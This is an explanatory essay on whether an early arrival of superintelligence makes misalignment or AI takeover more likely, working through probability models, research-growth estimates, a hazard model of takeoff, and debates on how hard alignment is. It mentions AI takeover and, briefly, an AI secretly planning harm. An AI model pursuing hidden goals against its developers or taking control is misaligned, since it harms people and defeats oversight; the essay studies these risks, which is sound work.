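# Whether an Early Arrival of Superintelligence Makes Misalignment More Likely

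## What it means for risk to depend on when AI arrives

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying. Much of the worry about it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says such a system "could end up pursuing goals that no human being desires". If it is far cleverer than the people in charge of it, they may have no way to correct it.

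Many people who worry about this also hold a belief about dates: superintelligence is more likely to be misaligned if it arrives soon than if it arrives late, because researchers will have had less time to learn how to align it. Written as an inequality, the claim is

P(misaligned | early arrival) > P(misaligned | late arrival)

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the probability that superintelligence is misaligned, given that it arrives in some early period, and the right side is the same probability for some later period. The inequality doesn't specify how likely an early arrival is or how far apart the two probabilities are. Probabilities of 31% and 30% would satisfy it, and so would 90% and 5%, though only the second pair would give much reason to care about the date.

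It also matters which outcome the probability describes. Most published estimates concern AI takeover, meaning an irreversible loss of human control to misaligned AI, and some concern human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean different outcomes like these. Extra time could change the probability of one outcome but not another. For example, a government with ten years to prepare might contain a misaligned system that would have overpowered an unprepared government. The extra years would then lower the chance of takeover without changing the chance of misalignment.

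### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is the time from now until AI reaches a stated level. People usually mean human-level AI, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), which can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

The timeline can be short while the takeoff is long, or the reverse. If developers reach human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2040, the timeline is short and the takeoff long. If they reach human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046, the timeline is long and the takeoff short. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2014, so its forecasts are old, but the survey usefully separated takeoff from timelines. It asked experts to assume that machines could already carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and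 to estimate how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

This makes "when AI arrives" an ambiguous phrase. Picture two histories that both reach superintelligence in 2035. In one, human-level AI comes in 2028 and seven years of takeoff follow; in the other it comes in 2034 and takeoff lasts a year. The total time is the same, but in the first history people have seven years in which to study human-level systems and put them to work, and in the second they have one. (Whether short timelines and short takeoffs tend to come together is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

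The term "slow takeoff" can also mislead. In *thomas larsen's shortform*, Thomas Larsen notes that one definition requires the economy to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen finds this cut-off arbitrary and objects that the term easily leads people to assume other things, such as that people have recognized the danger or that alignment has become much easier. Larsen prefers to name two milestones and state the time between them. This is a good practice, because an argument about dates can easily go wrong if it treats "slow" as meaning "safe".

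### Conditional risk and risk by a date

Each probability in the inequality is a conditional risk, meaning the probability of misalignment or takeover given that AI of a stated level arrives in a stated period. The risk by a date, such as 2035, is instead the probability that AI has arrived by then and gone wrong. It equals the probability of arrival by that date multiplied by the conditional risk given such an arrival.

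To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose conditional risk is 30% whatever the date of arrival, and the chance that AI arrives by 2035 at first looks like 40%. The risk by 2035 is then 40% of 30%, or 12%. If progress speeds up and the chance of arrival by 2035 rises to 80%, the risk by 2035 doubles to 24%. Early arrival is no more dangerous in itself than it was before, though anyone who follows only the 2035 figure will feel that things have become much worse. If AI is bound to arrive at some point, the risk over all time is still 30%, but more of it now falls before 2035.

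Now suppose conditional risk differs, at 60% if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late. These numbers are also invented, and AI is again certain to arrive at some point. If early and late arrival are equally likely, total risk is half of 60% plus half of 30%, or 45%. If faster progress raises the chance of early arrival to 80%, total risk this time rises by nine points, to 54%. In general, the rise in total risk equals the rise in the chance of early arrival multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks (here 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09), so faster progress doesn't change total risk if there is no gap.

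Published estimates often give the probability of a catastrophe by a certain date. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 14.4% chance of extinction within 100 years. A respondent could give a low number because they think powerful AI will be safe or because they doubt it will come this century, and the average does not distinguish between these reasons.

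An estimate of the risk from AI by a given date can sometimes be split into the chance that the AI arrives by then and the risk if it does. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, estimates the risk by 2070 from six premises. The first is that by then it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them. The other five include claims about the incentives to build such systems, the difficulty of aligning them, the disempowerment of humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. In the first draft, Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of 65% and all six together about 5%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of roughly 8% if the systems become feasible by 2070.

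Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. With the other premises unchanged, even complete certainty that the systems would be feasible by 2070 would raise the total only to 8%, so some of the increase must have come from judging the systems more dangerous once they could be built. Few estimates are detailed enough for this kind of check.

### Two readings of the claim

If the inequality holds, there are two ways to read it. On the causal reading, having less time itself makes misalignment more likely, so the risk would rise if superintelligence arrived ten years earlier in the same world, with the same technology and the same people. On the evidential reading, an early arrival is evidence about what kind of world we live in, and that kind of world may be dangerous whatever anyone does with the extra years.

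For comparison, hospital patients who go home after two days generally fare better than patients who stay for three weeks, mostly because they were less ill to begin with. Sending everyone home after two days would not make them healthier.

For AI, the hidden condition might be how easy progress is. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow to make, human-level AI comes later and the takeoff from there to superintelligence takes longer. Forethought also thinks that a faster takeoff makes AI takeover more likely. Together, these claims imply that early arrival would go with high risk even if a further decade of preparation did nothing to reduce it.

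An invented example shows that one reading can be true while the other is false. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the one where AI progress is easy, the risk is 50% whenever AI arrives, and AI has an 80% chance of arriving early. In the one where progress is hard, the risk is 20% whenever AI arrives, and AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. Someone who learns only that AI has arrived early should conclude that this is probably the easy world, and put the risk at 44%. Someone who learns only that it has arrived late should put the risk at 26%. The inequality holds by 18 percentage points, even though delay would not have reduced the risk in either world.

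An early arrival can also be mild evidence that superintelligence will be easier to align, because an early superintelligence would more likely come from today's methods. Developers now train models first on text written by people. Forethought suggests that the understanding of human values models gain from this text may make them unusually easy to align, compared with, say, a system that learned from scratch to win strategy games.

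Delay can reduce the risk of misalignment even when the risk is higher given late arrival than given early arrival. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, today's methods are enough, AI has an 80% chance of arriving early, and the risk is 20% if it arrives early and 10% if it arrives late. In the second, developers need new and less friendly methods, AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and the risk is 50% if it arrives early and 40% if it arrives late. Delay reduces the risk by ten percentage points in either world, but the overall risk is 26% given early arrival and 34% given late arrival, because late arrival is more likely in the riskier world.

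Evidence that safety researchers use extra years well supports the causal reading, but it does not settle whether news of a short timeline is bad news overall. A correlation between early arrival and high risk would not show that postponing AI makes it safer. Someone considering a delay needs the causal reading, while someone who has just read that progress is faster than expected, and wonders how worried to be, needs the causal and evidential effects together. Forecasters who give a risk for each arrival date are usually combining the two. Forethought's overall judgement, in what it describes as a rough research note, is that risk is quite likely lower on longer timelines.

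### Where the claim comes from

An early explicit statement of the claim appears in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which Carlsmith posted for feedback on 28 April 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied that the report's 5% estimate of the risk by 2070 failed a sanity check. Kokotajlo put the chance that the relevant systems would exist by 2035 at 60%, but thought Carlsmith would surely grant 10%. If the systems did arrive that soon, Kokotajlo thought the chance of catastrophe was about 50%. Even the 10% figure then yields a 5% risk by 2035, which equals Carlsmith's estimate for the whole period to 2070 and leaves no risk for the remaining 35 years.

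The arithmetic estimates risk by a date, but it uses a 50% conditional risk, which Kokotajlo defended by appealing to that date. Kokotajlo argued that if AI arrived by 2035, there would not have been much time for alignment research, takeoff would probably be fast, and society would have little time to react. There would also be few or no warning shots, the visible and survivable failures that might lead people to act before a worse one. Early arrival would cause the lack of research time, but its link to a fast takeoff is at least partly evidential, since Kokotajlo thought that if AI arrived that soon, a little more scaling up would quickly produce something much stronger. In a later reply, Kokotajlo said the timeline affects whether AI systems could disempower humanity, but not whether they would be willing to or whether they try to deceive people.

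Carlsmith did not accept the 50%. He replied that arrival by 2035 did not obviously imply a fast takeoff, and that warning shots seemed likely whether the systems came before or after 2035. The comment is valuable mainly because it revealed that the two disagreed about conditional risk as well as dates.

A year later, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explicitly made the causal claim that delay could lower the risk from superintelligence by giving people more time to work on alignment. It notes that researchers had put far more effort into predicting when superintelligence would arrive than into studying how the date affects the risk. It also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroid strikes, which build up for as long as humanity is exposed to them, and step risks, which come from a single dangerous transition. The creation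 of superintelligence is a step risk, so what matters is how well prepared people are when it happens. The paper's guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that this falls by about one percentage point with each year of research. At that rate, the risk would be 42% for an arrival in 2030 and 32% for an arrival in 2040.

The claim matters most in arguments that begin with the growth in computing power used to train AI. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, estimated how much computation a transformative system would need by making comparisons with biology, then extrapolated past progress to estimate when developers would have it. Others reason more loosely from similar trends. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of advanced AI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told an interviewer "I'm a believer in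 exponentials" and expected seriously dangerous AI sometime between 2025 and 2028. The argument then moves from such forecasts to superintelligence within years, and from that to catastrophe.

That last step, from "soon" to "probably disastrous", needs another premise. Even a reliable computing trend can only help predict when the danger will come. The belief about early arrival supplies the further assumption, often unstated, that alignment will not be ready by then. If alignment turned out to be easy, or just as hard in 2060 as in 2030, an earlier arrival would bring the danger forward without making disaster more likely.

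While considering an objection to its own thesis, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that people could hand most other problems to an aligned superintelligence, but not the problem of aligning it in the first place. The effect of a later arrival on alignment therefore depends on what people could do with the extra time. Researchers could get further with safety work, provided that the work makes progress and alignment is not equally hard at any date. A year might be more useful after human-level AI exists than before, because researchers could then study and use such systems. Developers could find and fix the faults in one model before building the next. Companies and governments could also use the time to prepare.

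## How much safety research can be done before AI arrives

The argument that less time for safety research means more risk has three steps. Safety researchers build up knowledge, such as methods for training a model towards the intended goals, seeing what goes on inside it and testing it. That knowledge lowers the chance that later systems cause a catastrophe. If superintelligence arrives sooner, people have less of that knowledge when they need it.

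Any of these steps could fail. Researchers might publish many papers without learning much. What they learn about today's models might not apply to superintelligent ones. Or they might do nearly all the useful work with AI's help in the last few months before superintelligence arrives, in which case the earlier years would contribute little. Even if all three steps hold, another year of research might halve the risk of misalignment or barely change it.

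### Work in a growing field

Suppose safety researchers do one unit of work this year and their field grows by 20% a year. They do 1.2 units next year and 1.44 the year after, or about 3.6 units over three years. Over ten years they do about 26 units, including 5.2 in the tenth year alone. If AI arrives after three years instead of ten, the field loses 70% of its time but 86% of its work, because it would have been largest in the years it loses.

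The AI safety field could realistically grow by 20% a year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical research and about 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The curve that best fits the number of technical staff since 2010 rises by 21% a year.

These counts are rough. The author guessed each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025. That assumption inflates the early counts and understates growth. One commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on extreme risks from AI, compared with about 50 in the analysis. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years would be about 35% a year. Another commenter noticed that each revision had raised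 the earlier figures, and suggested that the true number today might be 50 to 100% higher than the count.

Staff numbers also exclude people who work on safety outside the specialist organisations. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. Most of that growth came from researchers with no visible tie to a safety organisation or funder.

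Comparing 3.6 units with 26 still exaggerates the loss, because it leaves out the research done before this year. If the field has always grown by 20% a year, that earlier research amounts to 5 units. Three more years bring the total to 8.6 units, and ten more bring it to 31. An early arrival then leaves people with 28% of the research they would otherwise have had, compared with 14% when only new research is counted.

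Returns may also diminish, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first and people in a large field often duplicate one another's work. Suppose each doubling of all the work ever done adds the same amount of protection. At 20% annual growth, the total doubles every 3.8 years, so protection rises by the same amount each year, and three years provide exactly three tenths of the added protection that ten years would. On this assumption, the field has to keep growing just to keep progress steady, and an early arrival reduces the added protection only in proportion to the time lost.

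*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a similar picture. It says diminishing returns could slow progress in safety research, while more researchers could speed it up. It also expects safety work to become more relevant as superintelligence approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. It guesses that these factors roughly cancel, so that progress is linear. That seems as defensible as any other shape, so the more-than-proportional loss is only a possibility.

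Steady growth is not guaranteed either. Forethought reports that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members in AI safety, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, but warns that it could fizzle out or drift from its values. Forethought also doubts that the field could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars if it had little time to start new projects and train new researchers.

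### Research that has to happen in order

Some research can't go faster however many people join it. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares distinguishes work that many people can do at once from serial work, in which each step needs the result of the last. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that each take 25 years of consecutive work.

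Adding researchers would not solve any of the four problems sooner. If AI is 26 years away and an event brings it forward by two years, all four will be unsolved when it arrives, even if the same event instantly completes the other 900 person-years of work.

Soares considers research on how existing models behave mostly parallel, because many people can observe the models at the same time. Theoretical work is more serial, since someone has to find the right concepts before others can build on them. Soares sees a pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics in which a new generation finds a better framework only after growing up with a half-right one. Soares has also observed that leading alignment researchers mostly pursue separate ideas, so a talented newcomer tends to start another long project without shortening the existing ones.

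In the toy model, the arrival date affects the outcome only around the 25-year mark. Delaying arrival from 24 years to 26 turns failure into success, but delaying it from three years to ten makes no difference, because both dates mean failure.

Because the length of the serial work is uncertain, the chance of finishing it before superintelligence arrives rises gradually with each extra year. Suppose, for illustration, that the longest problem is equally likely to take any time up to 50 years, whatever the size of the field. The chance that it is unfinished is then 94% after three years and 80% after ten, falling by two percentage points a year. On this view, an earlier arrival does raise the risk, though the difference in risk between two dates in the near future might be smaller than the growth in staff would suggest.

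The main question is how much of alignment research is serial, and readers of Soares's note disagreed about it. One objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineers can often work in parallel, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Another replied that having many engineers helps only once it is clear what they should build, and that alignment had not reached that stage.

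The field has grown mostly in research that can be done in parallel. In the 2025 staff count, the largest categories are experiments on language models, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a miscellaneous group that is also largely experimental. Only eight of the roughly 600 technical staff work at active organisations classed under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. If Soares is right about where the bottleneck lies, the growth figures are little help in predicting how soon researchers will get past it.

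Another reader questioned whether people need a complete theory. An unrigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for AI up to a certain level, and people could then use that AI to extend the craft to the next level. The craft would have to stay ahead of the AI at every stage, so this plan depends more on a slow takeoff than on a long timeline.

The 25 years in the toy model also depend on people doing the thinking. A faster or better thinker could get through the same serial steps in less time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that once AI automates research, adding simulated researchers might produce a slower explosion of progress than expected, or none, if research is hard to do in parallel. But Epoch AI also notes that each AI system could develop better research judgement much more quickly than people can, which would shorten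 the serial work itself. The same limits on parallel research would apply to companies trying to make AI more capable, so those limits might lengthen takeoff and give safety researchers more time during it.

### What knowledge does to the risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives equations for how much protection each unit of work provides, which a count of units leaves out. Gan models takeoff, defined here as the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is AI takeover.

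The central quantity is the hazard: how likely the catastrophe is to strike in a given month if people have escaped it so far. Safety knowledge, which Gan writes as S, scales it down:

hazard = (hazard without any safety knowledge) × e^(−S)

Gan measures knowledge by its effect. Raising S by 0.69 halves the hazard, and raising it by another 0.69 halves it again. The hazards of all the months of takeoff add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

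P = 1 − e^(−H)

When H is small, the probability of catastrophe is nearly equal to it. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. As H grows, the probability falls further below it, because the danger in later months counts only if people have survived the earlier ones.

Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The forecasting group supposed, "for the sake of example", that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. The group thought the chance might fall to around 40%, with the US still ahead of China, if the US government required outside assessors to judge each company's risk and capped that risk. Gan treats the capped case as if companies spent 12 extra months on safety research at the usual rate at the start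 of takeoff, then continued as they would have without the cap.

A 75% probability means that e^(−H) is 0.25, so H is 1.386. Each extra month of research adds 0.0861 to S, which removes 8.3% of all later hazard (the safety yield). These reductions compound, so after 12 months later hazard falls to e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356, of its former level. Multiplying 1.386 by 0.356 gives 0.493, which corresponds to a probability of 39%. Companies also run some risk during the extra year because they already have a fairly capable model, which adds 0.018 and brings H to 0.511 and the probability to 40%.

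The result depends heavily on the yield. The table applies the same formula to other yields and to a lower starting risk, closer to the 5 to 10% medians Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. The table leaves out the small hazard during the extra year.

| Safety yield | Share of later hazard left after 12 months | Risk, starting from 75% | Risk, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% a month | 0.356 | 39% | 3.7% |
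| Half as much knowledge a month | 0.597 | 56% | 6.1% |
| Zero | 1 | 75% | 10% |

The same year of safety research lowers the risk by 36 percentage points for someone who initially estimates it at 75%, and by about six points for someone who starts at 10%. For someone who starts at 99%, it lowers the risk by 18 points, to 81%. The research removes the same fraction of the hazard in each case. People who agree about how productive safety research is can therefore disagree about how much the arrival date matters, just because they start from different estimates of the risk.

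The 56% in the table is probably too low if research is only half as productive, because it is still based on a 75% risk at full speed. In Gan's model, a company does some safety research even at full speed, and if that research is less productive, the company enters the later stages with less protection. When Gan keeps the underlying dangers fixed and halves only the productivity of research, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5%, and an extra year lowers it to about 81%.

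Gan also assumes a limit on how far resources can replace time. Half of ordinary learning needs no computing power set aside for safety, since a company learns some things by watching its models in use. The other half rises only with the square root of the share of computing power devoted to safety. A company that raised this share from 5% to 100% would learn about 2.7 times as fast, and so would still need more than four months to learn what it would otherwise learn in a year. These settings are illustrative, but they give some idea of how a crash programme could make up for part of the lost time but not all of it.

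### Where the yield comes from

None of this is evidence that time helps. Gan chose the 8.3% yield because it lowers a 75% risk to 40% after 12 months, and both risk figures were the AI Futures Project's judgments. If the group had guessed 70% instead of 40%, the same procedure would have produced a much lower yield. Gan acknowledges that the numbers "are not estimates". The model is useful for working out what a given belief about research implies, but not for testing that belief.

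Another problem with reading the 8.3% as the value of a month of research is that the regulation the AI Futures Project had in mind would do more than delay AI. The group also expected it to push companies towards safer but more expensive kinds of AI, closer monitoring, and the withdrawal of any model caught misbehaving. Some of the fall from 75% to 40% presumably comes from those measures, but Gan credits all of it to 12 months of research. Even someone who accepts both of the group's judgments should therefore think the 8.3% is too high.

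The extra year also comes at the start of takeoff, when AI can already do all of a software engineer's job, whereas a later arrival date would mostly add years before that point. Applying the model to those earlier years requires knowing their yield, which Gan doesn't try to estimate. If their yield were a tenth of the fitted rate, delaying takeoff by one year would lower the risk from 75% to 71%, and delaying it by ten years would lower it to 39%. If their yield were zero, a delay would not change the risk through this mechanism, no matter how much an extra year during takeoff would help.

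*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that the risk starts at 50% and that each ordinary year before superintelligence arrives lowers it by one percentage point. The starting figure is a compromise between two estimates. The paper suggests that the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment at all, and that serious effort might reduce it to 10%, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for this century. The rate amounts to a guess that alignment would take about 50 years to solve.

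In Gan's terms, a fall from 50% to 49% removes about 3% of the hazard, while the fitted yield removes 64% in a year. Neither figure comes from data, though part of the roughly twentyfold gap may be real, since a year with highly capable AI could well be more productive than a year without it.

According to Gan, nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. It is hard to see how anyone could measure this directly, since the catastrophe has never happened. Counts of staff and papers only measure effort. Dario Amodei has argued that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could a few years earlier, but Gan notes that this does not give regulators a number they can rely on.

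The risk also depends heavily on whether safety knowledge from one generation of AI still works on the next. In the basic model, it lasts indefinitely. Gan tests this assumption with a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. During the pause, the company moves the computing power it would have used to make AI more capable into safety research, and so learns about twice as fast as usual. This reduces the risk from 75% to 15% if all the knowledge carries over to the final system, but only to about 31% if half of it is lost.

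Safety research done before takeoff probably loses more of its value than research done later, because the models it studies are less like a superintelligence. A technique developed on a 2026 model might help little with a superintelligence in 2040, particularly if developers have changed their methods by then. This weakens the case that progress would accumulate over many extra years of early research. The problem is smaller for general skills, such as knowing how to design a convincing test, because they are likely to stay useful as models change.

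### When waiting adds risk

Extra time can also do harm. Gan applies Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks to AI itself. State hazard comes from continuing to use a model that developers have already built. It builds up over time because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan treats it as depending on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes.

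Slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. If researchers use those months well, the protection they gain can easily outweigh the added hazard. If they learn nothing, the delay only increases the risk. Suppose a company waits for a year at the start of takeoff while its computing power stays the same. With a yield of zero, the wait adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and raises the risk from 75% to about 76%. The increase is small because the first models of takeoff are not very dangerous in Gan's scenario.

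Gan calculates the value of an extra month by multiplying the knowledge gained by the hazard still to come, then subtracting the hazard from the current model during that month, which grows as the models improve. At the start of takeoff, an extra month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024, or 0.117. By about month 16 of the 18-month takeoff, the value is negative, because the current model is very dangerous and little of takeoff is left for new knowledge to protect. This result assumes that research is equally productive throughout. The AI Futures Project would rather have extra time late in takeoff, partly because more capable AI could help with alignment. When Gan assumes that productivity triples during takeoff and half the early knowledge fades, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start to about month nine.

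If research yields nothing, slowing the whole takeoff raises the risk more than an early wait does, because it also adds months at the most dangerous levels. In one of Gan's cases, a company devotes much less computing power to making AI more capable, and takeoff lasts 30 months instead of 18. With a research yield of zero, this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

Growth in computing power can change whether an early pause raises or lowers the risk. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the company resumes with more of it and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. But this result assumes that taking a step quickly is no more dangerous than taking it slowly. Many people worry that a stock of unused computing power (a compute overhang) would cause a jump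 in capability too sudden for anyone to handle, in which case the pause could easily make things worse.

Waiting exposes people to state hazard from AI only once fairly dangerous AI exists. Before then, it mainly exposes them to other dangers, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares with the benefit of alignment research. Using Ord's estimates, the paper puts the combined risk of existential catastrophe from natural events, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. Its guess for the benefit of a year's alignment work is about 300 times larger. The comparison is much closer for other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other risks of human origin combine to about 8% this century, compared with 10% for AI.

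These dangers matter to whether delay would be good overall, but most of them don't affect the chance that superintelligence is misaligned once it arrives. An asteroid strike in 2040 might prevent anyone from building superintelligence, but it would not make a system built in 2050 harder to align. War could be an exception. According to the paper, hostile governments would find it harder to cooperate on safety and would be more tempted to race. The paper also raises the concern that cheaper hardware will let small teams with no safety staff build superintelligence. Either effect could cancel some of the benefit of extra research, but the paper does not estimate how much.

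## Whether the date matters if alignment is equally hard at any time

Some people doubt that the date matters at all, because they see the difficulty of alignment as a fact about the problem. If there is a workable method for giving a superintelligence the goals its developers intend, it is as complicated in 2030 as in 2060, just as a proof in geometry has the same number of steps whatever year someone finds it. The results of a given training method don't depend on the year either. A superintelligence built with today's methods will be safe even if it arrives early, provided those methods reliably produce systems with the intended goals. If they reliably produce systems with other goals, using the same methods later will only postpone the catastrophe.

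Alignment may well be equally hard at any time, but the date superintelligence arrives could still matter. The difficulty of alignment is the amount of work it needs, while the chance of misalignment also depends on whether people have done that work when superintelligence arrives. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes this distinction in *Alignment is not solved* (2026): "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Similarly, a climber with four hours of daylight is less likely to reach the top of a mountain than one with fourteen, even though the mountain is the same height.

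Let W be the years of work that alignment still needs, and T the years until superintelligence arrives. Developers fail if W is greater than T, so

P(misaligned | arrival after T years) = P(W > T)

Fixed difficulty means W does not depend on T. The risk can still fall as T grows, and the difference in risk between any two dates is the probability that W lies between them.

If alignment is equally hard at any time, the date is therefore irrelevant only in certain cases. Alignment might be so easy that developers will succeed even if superintelligence arrives soon, or so hard that they will fail after any delay people could realistically arrange. It might also be impossible to work on in advance, so waiting ten years would not help.

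### A worked example

To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment needs no extra work and a 30% chance that it needs more than anyone will ever have time to do. In the remaining 40% of cases, it needs between 0 and 20 years of work, with every length in that range equally likely.

If AI arrives in three years, developers fail whenever alignment is hopeless and in 17/20 of the middle case, so the risk is 30% + 40% × 17/20, or 64%. If AI arrives in 15 years, they still fail whenever alignment is hopeless, but in only 5/20 of the middle case, so the risk is 30% + 40% × 5/20, or 40%. The table shows the same calculation for people with other beliefs.

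| No extra work needed | 0 to 20 years needed | More than anyone will have | Risk if AI arrives in 3 years | Risk if AI arrives in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 64% | 40% |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| 94% | 5% | 1% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 94.3% | 91.3% |

All four people agree that alignment is equally hard at any date. The date matters a great deal to the person who gives the middle case 40%, and much less to the one who gives it 10%, though both put the risk above 50% if AI arrives in three years. For both the optimist and the pessimist in the last two rows, the extra 12 years lower the risk by three percentage points, which is more than half of the optimist's risk. Beliefs like these could explain why some individual forecasts barely change with the date.

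The risk also depends on the range of years the middle case covers. If its 40% covered only 0 to 5 years of work, the risk would be 46% for an arrival in three years and would reach its floor of 30% after five. If it covered 0 to 100 years, the risk would be 69% after three years and still 64% after 15. If useful work could begin only two years before superintelligence, people would get two years of it whenever superintelligence arrived, and with the original 20-year range the risk would be 66% at either date.

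Nobody knows how likely the middle case is, but giving it only 10% means believing that alignment is almost certainly either trivial or hopeless. Someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude might think alignment could take anywhere from five weeks to 1,000 years of work, with 1 to 10 years exactly as likely as 10 to 100, and so on for every tenfold range. For this person, the risk of misalignment is 63% if superintelligence arrives in three years and 46% if it arrives in 15. Raising the upper limit to a million years would shrink the gap from 17 points to ten, so the effect of the date depends on how likely one thinks it is that alignment is hopeless. Still, not knowing how hard alignment is seems to be a reason to think the date matters.

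### Who thinks alignment is easy, and who thinks it is hopeless

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes much the same range. In its optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kinds more common. In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but enough focused scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic hoped above all to improve the outcome in the intermediate scenarios, where it thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized effect.

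Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until somebody builds very powerful AI. The good behaviour of current models is therefore weak evidence about which scenario is real. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, makes a similar point. Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn by a colleague, Chris Olah, on which the steam engine is near the easy end, the Apollo programme is harder, and P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in computer science, is harder still. If developers only had to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect, alignment would be a steam-engine problem. Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, but sees little evidence against an Apollo-sized problem, because people can still check what current models do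 and the hard part begins when they can't.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think alignment is fairly easy. Their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes much of its reasoning in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argue that developers can read and change every connection in an artificial network, whereas parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, through example, reward and punishment. Developers make these changes by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the connections to improve the network's performance. If an AI were secretly planning murder, Pope and Belrose argue, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and repurpose it to improve performance. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like and reset the AI's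 memory each time. If the risk is 1%, delay can lower it by at most one percentage point.

Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that having all the numbers inside a model is very different from understanding them. He agreed that access to those numbers is a reason for hope, and that researchers could probably work out what goes on inside AI systems eventually. But interpretability research is slow, and he worries that things may happen in the wrong order, so his objection is more about time than difficulty. Byrnes objects instead that people might not use an easy solution even if they had one. Some would build an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal, whether to get rich, to win a war, or just to see what happens.

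Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect near-certain disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Both want governments to stop development for a very long time, even though the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, taken alone, suggests that the date is irrelevant. Waiting for a solution would make little sense if alignment were impossible.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thinks alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky imagines that we obtain a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He thinks people could probably use its simple, reliable ideas to build an aligned superintelligence in six months. In his view, people lack that century of learning and a second try if the first dangerous system goes wrong. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares calls it "flatly false" that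 his pessimism comes from thinking alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He says a big reason for his pessimism is that almost nobody seems to be working on the technical problems that matter most.

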